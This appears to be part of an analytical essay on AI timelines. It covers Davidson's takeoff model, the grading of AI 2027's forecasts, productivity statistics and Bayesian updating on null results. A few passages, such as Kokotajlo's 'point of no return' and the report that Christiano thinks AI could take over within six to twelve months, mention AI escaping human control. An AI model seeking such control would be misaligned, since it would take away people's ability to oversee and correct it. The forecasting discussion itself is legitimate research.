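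### Davidson: three years from a fifth of the work to all of it

How much warning we get from the economy also depends on how quickly AI goes from doing some work to doing all of it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

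Davidson starts with difficulty. His best guess is that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, where effective compute combines the quantity of computing with the quality of the algorithms. He then works out how fast developers would cross that gap:

1. Human investment alone would raise effective compute about 3-fold a year, which takes eight years.
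2. A fuller model with extra bottlenecks, but still without help from AI, gives about 12 years.
3. Letting AI speed up research and economic growth along the way cuts this to about five.
4. Running the model many times with different assumptions gives a median of about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

The first guess matters most, but it is the weakest because Davidson considers any gap from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. He also leaves out delays between developing AI and using it.

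Davidson's starting point, AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, would be worth about $10 trillion a year if everyone who could profit from it used it. World GDP is about $100 trillion and workers receive about half, so a fifth of their work is worth $10 trillion and 1% is worth about $0.5 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined annual revenue run rate of $131 billion. If each dollar buys $3 of output, AI is adding roughly $0.4 trillion a year, which puts actual use near 1% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's measure is what AI could do, though, and that may be well ahead of use.

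If AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2027, Davidson's median estimate would put full automation in 2030. Firms might take the first year to adapt, and statisticians need several quarters to confirm a trend. A clear rise in national productivity could therefore show up in the data only a year or less before full automation. Davidson decided against measuring takeoff by GDP growth because bottlenecks could delay the effect on output even while AI's abilities grew explosively.

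### What AI 2027 predicted for 2025

In 2021 Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post with dated predictions for the next five years of AI. *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the AI 2027 scenario, says Kokotajlo got nearly everything right but lists three errors. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

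In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, by the end of that year. The story includes numbers, and its authors checked the first batch in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026):

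| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

AI's uplift to research was also lower than forecast. AI Futures Project told a reader that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because it was made before METR published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down. By late 2025, uplift was about where the forecasters had thought it was at the start of the year.

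For each quantity, the authors estimated the pace of real progress relative to the story. Averaging the categories gave a pace of about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors prefer the lower number. At 65%, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

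These results don't fit well with Patel's view that models are becoming impressive faster than they are becoming useful. In 2025, revenue exceeded the short-timeline prediction, while the coding test score fell far short of its prediction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which a wider group of forecasters made the same errors. They expected a score of 88% on the same test by the end of 2025, but the best was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

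### The markers for the end of 2026

AI 2027's scenario also gives the leading company annual revenue of $55 billion at the end of 2026. Anthropic's run rate was already $81 billion on 31 October.

**Valuation** was forecast to reach $2.5 trillion, about 45 times revenue. In late 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 25 times revenue. At that ratio, Anthropic's October run rate would imply a valuation of about $2 trillion. A leading company could therefore miss this marker even with revenue well ahead of the forecast, because investors were more cautious than expected.

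**Research uplift** was forecast to reach 1.9, meaning that AI would make research on AI software 1.9 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also 1.9, but it covers all AI progress, including gains from bigger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't necessarily speed up. METR credits four fifths of the acceleration to AI assistance, and counting only that share lowers the estimate to about 1.7. If half of normal progress comes from bigger runs and AI doesn't speed up that half, software research must be going about 2.4 times as fast. The same calculation gives about 1.6 if it starts from METR's estimate of 1.4, which includes other labs' models. The forecast of 1.9 lies between these two results, so uplift may or may not have reached it.

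This matters because the authors now give uplift the most weight. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) compares forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, and favors uplift partly because it is clearer what level of uplift corresponds to automated coding.

**The 80% time horizon** for coding was forecast to reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours. On the assumption used earlier, the model that METR put at 16 hours or more in May has an 80% horizon of at least four hours. Reaching 120 hours from four takes almost five doublings. METR's estimates doubled about four times in the 15 months before May, so they would have to grow more than twice as fast to reach 120 hours by December. Progress is probably behind the forecast, but METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long.

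### Which of these can productivity statistics contradict?

AI Futures Project's grading doesn't cover GDP or national productivity. Davidson reports that, with the same assumptions about how much compute training requires, the median date for AGI is 2053 in Cotra's forecasting model and 2043 in his own. Neither date implies anything unusual in 2026. A newer set of scenarios from Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, describes 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by then, and in the extreme one, GDP grows 15% a year.

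The forecast by Acemoglu, a sceptic, implies a total productivity gain of less than 0.2% after two and a half years, which is too small to detect in the statistics. Usage surveys offer better evidence against him. By mid-2025 Americans were already using generative AI for a larger share of their working hours than the share of tasks he expects AI to do profitably within the decade. This weakens his assumption but doesn't refute it, because using AI for an hour isn't the same as automating an hour's work profitably.

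| Forecast | What it implies for growth or productivity by 2026 | Do today's statistics contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| 8% world growth by 2025, if transformative AI had an even chance by 2032 | Near-even chance of 8% growth | Yes |
| Christiano's test, with output doubling in 2029 | About 7 extra points in the example | Yes |
| Christiano's test, with no date | Nothing yet | No |
| Kokotajlo | Acceleration may come too late to matter | No |
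| Yudkowsky | Growth stays on trend | No, they match it |
| Davidson | Nothing until AI can do far more work | No |
| *AI 2027* | No figure among those graded | No |
| Acemoglu | Under 0.2% in total | No, the gain is too small to detect |

The statistics are therefore strong evidence against a smooth acceleration to a transformed economy before about 2030. They are much weaker evidence against the shortest current timelines, because few people with those timelines predicted a productivity boom by 2026.

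### Can anyone test a view that predicts nothing until too late?

The last column raises a problem for Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky. If they expect ordinary growth until the decisive moment, no productivity figure before then could prove them wrong. Christiano pressed Yudkowsky on this in 2021 and offered to bet on almost any near-term trend in AI, since someone who expects sudden breaks in progress should give different odds on ordinary trends.

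The objection is right about Yudkowsky's claim on GDP. Sceptics also predicted flat growth, so the claim's supporters can't count the past few years as a success either. The claim could still be true, since GDP would give no warning even if it were, but its supporters should be able to point to other early signs.

Kokotajlo's AI 2027 gave numbers for revenue, uplift and coding that could have turned out far too high, which would have moved its dates a long way. It was published about 23 months before the point at which its story has AI automating coding. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 23 months become about three years. At 20%, they would have become almost ten, and the forecast would no longer count as a short timeline. Moving the date in proportion to the shortfall is reasonable, but it assumes that the steps in the story are the right ones and measures only how fast the world is moving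 through them. Every marker up to automated coding could be on time even if automated coding turned out not to lead to superintelligence. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and his coauthors guessed that at the end of the year it would still be hard to be very confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

Kokotajlo's claim that the point of no return comes before growth accelerates is harder to test. He defines an acceleration as world economic growth of 9% a year or more. If AI raised growth to that rate while people still had as much control over AI as they do now, that would be strong evidence against his claim.

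## How much should a forecaster update on a null result?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far flat productivity should lower a forecast. It uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 30% probability means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio of one leaves the forecast unchanged, and a ratio below one lowers it.

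### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. At the end of 2026, she looks at the national statistics and finds no gain that economists can credit to AI. She thinks this result had a 95% chance if transformative AI isn't coming by 2030, with the other 5% allowing for AI that raises productivity as computers did but isn't transformative. If transformative AI is coming by 2030, she puts the chance of seeing no gain yet at 80%, because large gains could arrive late and the statistics can't detect small ones.

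The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.95, or 0.84. Her odds fall from 0.43 to 0.36, which is a probability of about 27%.

A second forecaster also starts at 30% and agrees about the 95%. But he thinks AI that close to transforming the economy would probably already be making firms much more productive, so he puts the chance of seeing no gain at only 30%. His likelihood ratio is 0.32, so his forecast falls to about 12%.

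These inputs are illustrative, since there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to estimate them from. But they show that the dispute is over how likely a null result was if transformative AI is near, because the two forecasters saw the same statistics and differ only on that. Sceptics who say that such AI would already show up in the figures are claiming that this chance is low. Kokotajlo's arguments about cost, speed and secrecy are reasons to think it is high. The 95% matters much less, since changing it to 85% would only raise the first forecaster's result from 27% to 29%.

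### What a visible gain would do

The same inputs determine how much each forecaster should update on a large gain. The first forecaster gave a large gain a 20% chance if transformative AI is near and a 5% chance otherwise, a ratio of four, so seeing one would raise her forecast from 30% to about 63%. It would raise the second forecaster's from 30% to about 86%.

The possible fall and rise in a forecaster's estimate have to balance once each is weighted by its probability. The first forecaster gave a null result a probability of about 90%, so a small fall after a null offsets a large rise after a gain. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, applies this principle to people who become much more worried each time a better model appears. If they could have foreseen the model, they should have been more worried already. Similarly, anyone who dismisses flat statistics because gains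 are unlikely this early has to raise their estimate a lot if a large gain appears.

A forecaster can avoid updating on a null result only by considering it equally likely whether or not transformative AI is near. Yudkowsky's view of GDP comes close to implying this, but then a visible productivity gain shouldn't change his forecast either.

How much a gain should count depends heavily on the 5% chance that ordinary AI would produce it. If that chance were 15%, seeing the gain would raise the first forecaster's 30% to only 36%. A rise of one percentage point in productivity growth would be modest evidence, because computers produced about that much in the late 1990s. A five-point rise would be much stronger evidence, because no ordinary technology has come close to that.

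*The Jagged Boom*, a 2026 blog post, sets a threshold of this kind. Its author expects GDP growth to stay within historical norms until 2030 while AI improves daily life in ways GDP misses, such as saved time and avoided pain. The author offers a bet: if US growth averages more than 5% from 2027 to 2029, the author reads four books chosen by the other side, and otherwise the other side reads one. Those stakes favour the author only if the chance of such growth is below 20%.

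Sceptics have to apply the same rule to evidence they dislike. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes Witkin, a critic of METR's time-horizon graph, who claims that the proper update from it "is zero". That would require a likelihood ratio of exactly one. Measurement flaws could bring the ratio close to one, but it is hard to believe that such a steep rise would be just as likely if transformative AI were many decades away.

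### What weakens a null

Noise can hide real gains from AI, so a null result from an insensitive statistic can be weak evidence even when a reported gain would be strong evidence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI is already producing large gains if transformative AI is near, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the statistics always detected such gains, a null would lower a 30% forecast that transformative AI is near to 16%. If they missed half of them, a null would lower the forecast only to 24%. In both cases, a reported gain would be six times as likely if transformative AI is near as if it isn't, as long as the statistics gave no false alarms.

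In METR's 2025 trial, programmers took 19% longer with AI, but a single study can be very noisy. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates what other trials of the same question might find. One trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so the reanalysis uses the variation seen in collections of medical and economic trials. Based on the economic trials, AI's average effect could plausibly range from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking almost three times as long. Depending on the assumptions, the probability that AI slows such programmers down on average is between 66% and 79%. For a forecaster who had thought a slowdown and a speed-up equally likely, the trial multiplies the odds of a slowdown by two to four. Results may vary more or less between AI trials than between medical or economic ones, but a single trial gives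 no better way to estimate that variation.

**Old models** add another step to the inference, because the trial tested tools from early 2025 and the forecast is about systems that might exist in 2030. Suppose the forecaster thought those early tools had a 60% chance of speeding up experienced programmers if transformative AI was coming by 2030, and a 50% chance if it wasn't. Learning for certain that they caused a slowdown would lower her probability of transformative AI by 2030 from 30% to about 26%. A noisy trial that only tripled her odds of a slowdown would lower it to about 28%.

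Unlike noise, mismeasurement doesn't shrink with more data. If a statistic leaves out free services, more quarters of data won't add them. METR's later experiment has a similar problem, since the developers who refuse to work without AI may be the ones AI helps most. If a study would find nothing whether or not AI helped, its null result has a likelihood ratio of one and gives a forecaster no reason to update.

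### Why five nulls are not five times the evidence

A sceptic can cite many disappointing results, including national statistics, surveys of executives, Danish payroll records, company pilots and a trial with programmers. If these five were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 0.84, our forecaster would multiply the ratios to get 0.42, and her forecast would fall from 30% to 15%.

But the results may share a cause. People may still have been using AI too little for any of the studies to detect an effect. Before seeing the results, she put the chance of this at 75% if transformative AI is near and 94% if it isn't. If use was high enough, each study still had a one-in-five chance of missing the gain. One null then lowers her probability that transformative AI is near from 30% to 26.5%, and all five lower it only to 25.5%. The later nulls add little because after the first she already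 suspects that use was too low, so she expects them.

The null results in the real studies share causes. Most of the data on Danish workers, company pilots and programmers date from before mid-2025, when AI tools were weaker. Some of the results also overlap, because the firms whose executives report no gain produce much of the output in the national figures. If most firms gained nothing, the national figures would show no gain either. A null result from people who used current models heavily would add much more evidence, because neither light use nor old models could explain it.

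Optimists can make the same mistake. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo reports that forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and coding speed all "independently" gave about the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The methods use different data, so their agreement is some evidence. But all three feed into one model, and Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for each. He and his coauthors acknowledge that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

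### Why the same null will count for more in 2028

A forecast for 2030 has a fixed date, so the time left for gains to appear is running out. How much this matters depends on the path the forecaster has in mind. Suppose she divides her 30% equally between a smooth path, on which growth rises for years beforehand, and a late jump, on which growth stays normal until shortly before the change. She gives no visible gain these probabilities:

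| If the truth is | No visible gain by end of 2026 | No visible gain by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2030, smooth path | 60% | 10% |
| Transformative AI by 2030, late jump | 100% | 90% |
| No transformative AI by 2030 | 95% | 90% |

Averaging the two paths gives the 80% in the first example. Her forecasts would then change as follows:

| | At the start | After a null in 2026 | If the null lasts through 2028 |
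|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth path | 15% | 10% | 2% |
| Late jump | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| Transformative AI by 2030, total | 30% | 27% | 19% |

The null result lowers her probability of transformative AI by 2030 by about three points in 2026 and another seven by 2028. Nearly all of the drop comes from the smooth path. The late jump becomes slightly more likely, because a null is what she would expect to see before one. From 2028, if transformative AI does still arrive by 2030, there will almost certainly be little warning in the economic data.

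A reviewer discussing *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* said that Dourado's doubts about an AI growth revolution made them more sceptical of Christiano's gradual takeoff and more open to a sudden one. The reviewer did not conclude that powerful AI was further away.

The total probability would not fall if the forecaster kept moving her date. If she always says "within four years," she can treat each year's null result as weak evidence without ever considering the results together.

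### What experts disagree about

The inputs above are guesses, but a survey shows what economists and others expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

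Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability by the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, and can shorten years of research to months or days.

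An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not firms were using it. Economists gave the slow scenario 39% on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. These are the median forecasts of annual US GDP growth, first overall and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario happens:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
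|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median comes near the 30% growth in Cotra's definition, even in the rapid scenario. In their written explanations, economists mostly cite slow adoption, with electricity and personal computers as precedents. They also mention ageing, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy.

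For 2030, the median economist surveyed expects labour productivity to grow 2.0% a year in the slow scenario and 3.2% in the rapid one. That 1.2-point difference would take about two and a half years to stand out from the noise in quarterly figures. Economists who hold these views should therefore expect no clear gain in 2026 even if AI is about to surpass people at most tasks, so a null result should hardly change their view of how fast AI is improving.

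Karger and colleagues also measured where the disagreement comes from. Two forecasters can differ because one thinks rapid progress is more likely, or because they expect different growth from the same progress. Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth without rapid progress. If they agree that rapid progress would bring 4% growth, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 40%, they forecast 2.2% and 2.8%. If instead both give it a 20% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 9%, they forecast 2.2% and 3.4%.

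In economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for 16.1% of the total variance, and disagreement about how fast AI will improve accounts for 0.3%. The rest, about 84%, comes from each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about the pace of improvement.

The gap is probably exaggerated. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so if one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different abilities under the same label, and that the historical data shown in the survey may have kept forecasts close to past growth. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey.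 Still, respondents in a separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts, as we would expect if views about effects matter most.

Productivity data should therefore be more useful for settling disagreements about AI's effects than about its pace of improvement. Researchers can test directly what AI can do, as they do with the Remote Labor Index. Once a forecaster knows the results, flat productivity is mostly evidence of how little firms are getting from AI of that quality. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly the next models will improve, which depends on chips, algorithms and the labs' own research. But if Patel is right that models are less useful than they look, a long run of flat productivity would be evidence that the tests miss something jobs require.

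### What has moved forecasters so far

Published updates based on productivity data are rare. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas originally wrote that the gains found in individual studies weren't yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he said the statistics were beginning to show signs of AI gains. This changed his view of AI's present effects, but he had already expected the figures to improve soon. The evidence was also limited, since productivity growth was close to zero in the first quarter of 2026.

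Kokotajlo used METR's later experiment as one input in predicting when an AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. His simplest model for this, in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, assumes that the speed-up programmers get from AI, minus one, doubles at regular intervals until they work about 20 times as fast as they would without it. His median estimates are a twofold speed-up now and a doubling every five months, which put the date in mid-2028, about 21 months after August 2026.

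Kokotajlo treats METR's smallest estimate, a speed-up of about 1.04, as roughly a lower limit. If this almost complete null were correct and the speed-up still doubled every five months, the forecast date would be a little under two years later, in spring 2030. If the null also meant that the speed-up doubles every ten months, the date would be early 2034. The forecast depends more on how fast the effect is growing than on its present size, and one null result is weak evidence about growth.

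The choice of measure can matter even more. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the AI 2027 team's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research had made only 17% of the progress they predicted, compared with 65% overall. If the speed-up had been their only measure, the scenario's date for automated coding would have moved from early 2027 to about 2036. By August the team put overall progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace.

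The largest updates came from tests of what AI can do:

- AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for replacing programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon results.
- *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee in March, revised a forecast after Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 programming tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.
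- Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* roughly doubled its author's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

The Redwood update implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. It would take five independent nulls with a ratio of 0.84 to cancel it.

These forecasters are open to evidence about productivity. In a LessWrong discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a commenter who is apparently one of its authors wrote that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up coding would be much better evidence than METR's time horizons. The commenter also suggested revenue as evidence, for example if sales of coding AI looked likely to pass the combined income of all software engineers.

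In November, METR's report on Anthropic led to another round of updates. AI Futures Project titled its new forecast "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, which would leave no time for the four years of fast growth he once expected to come first. Zvi thinks these forecasters are updating in the right direction but should have done so months earlier, because the labs had already been describing their faster pace. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worries that others now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.
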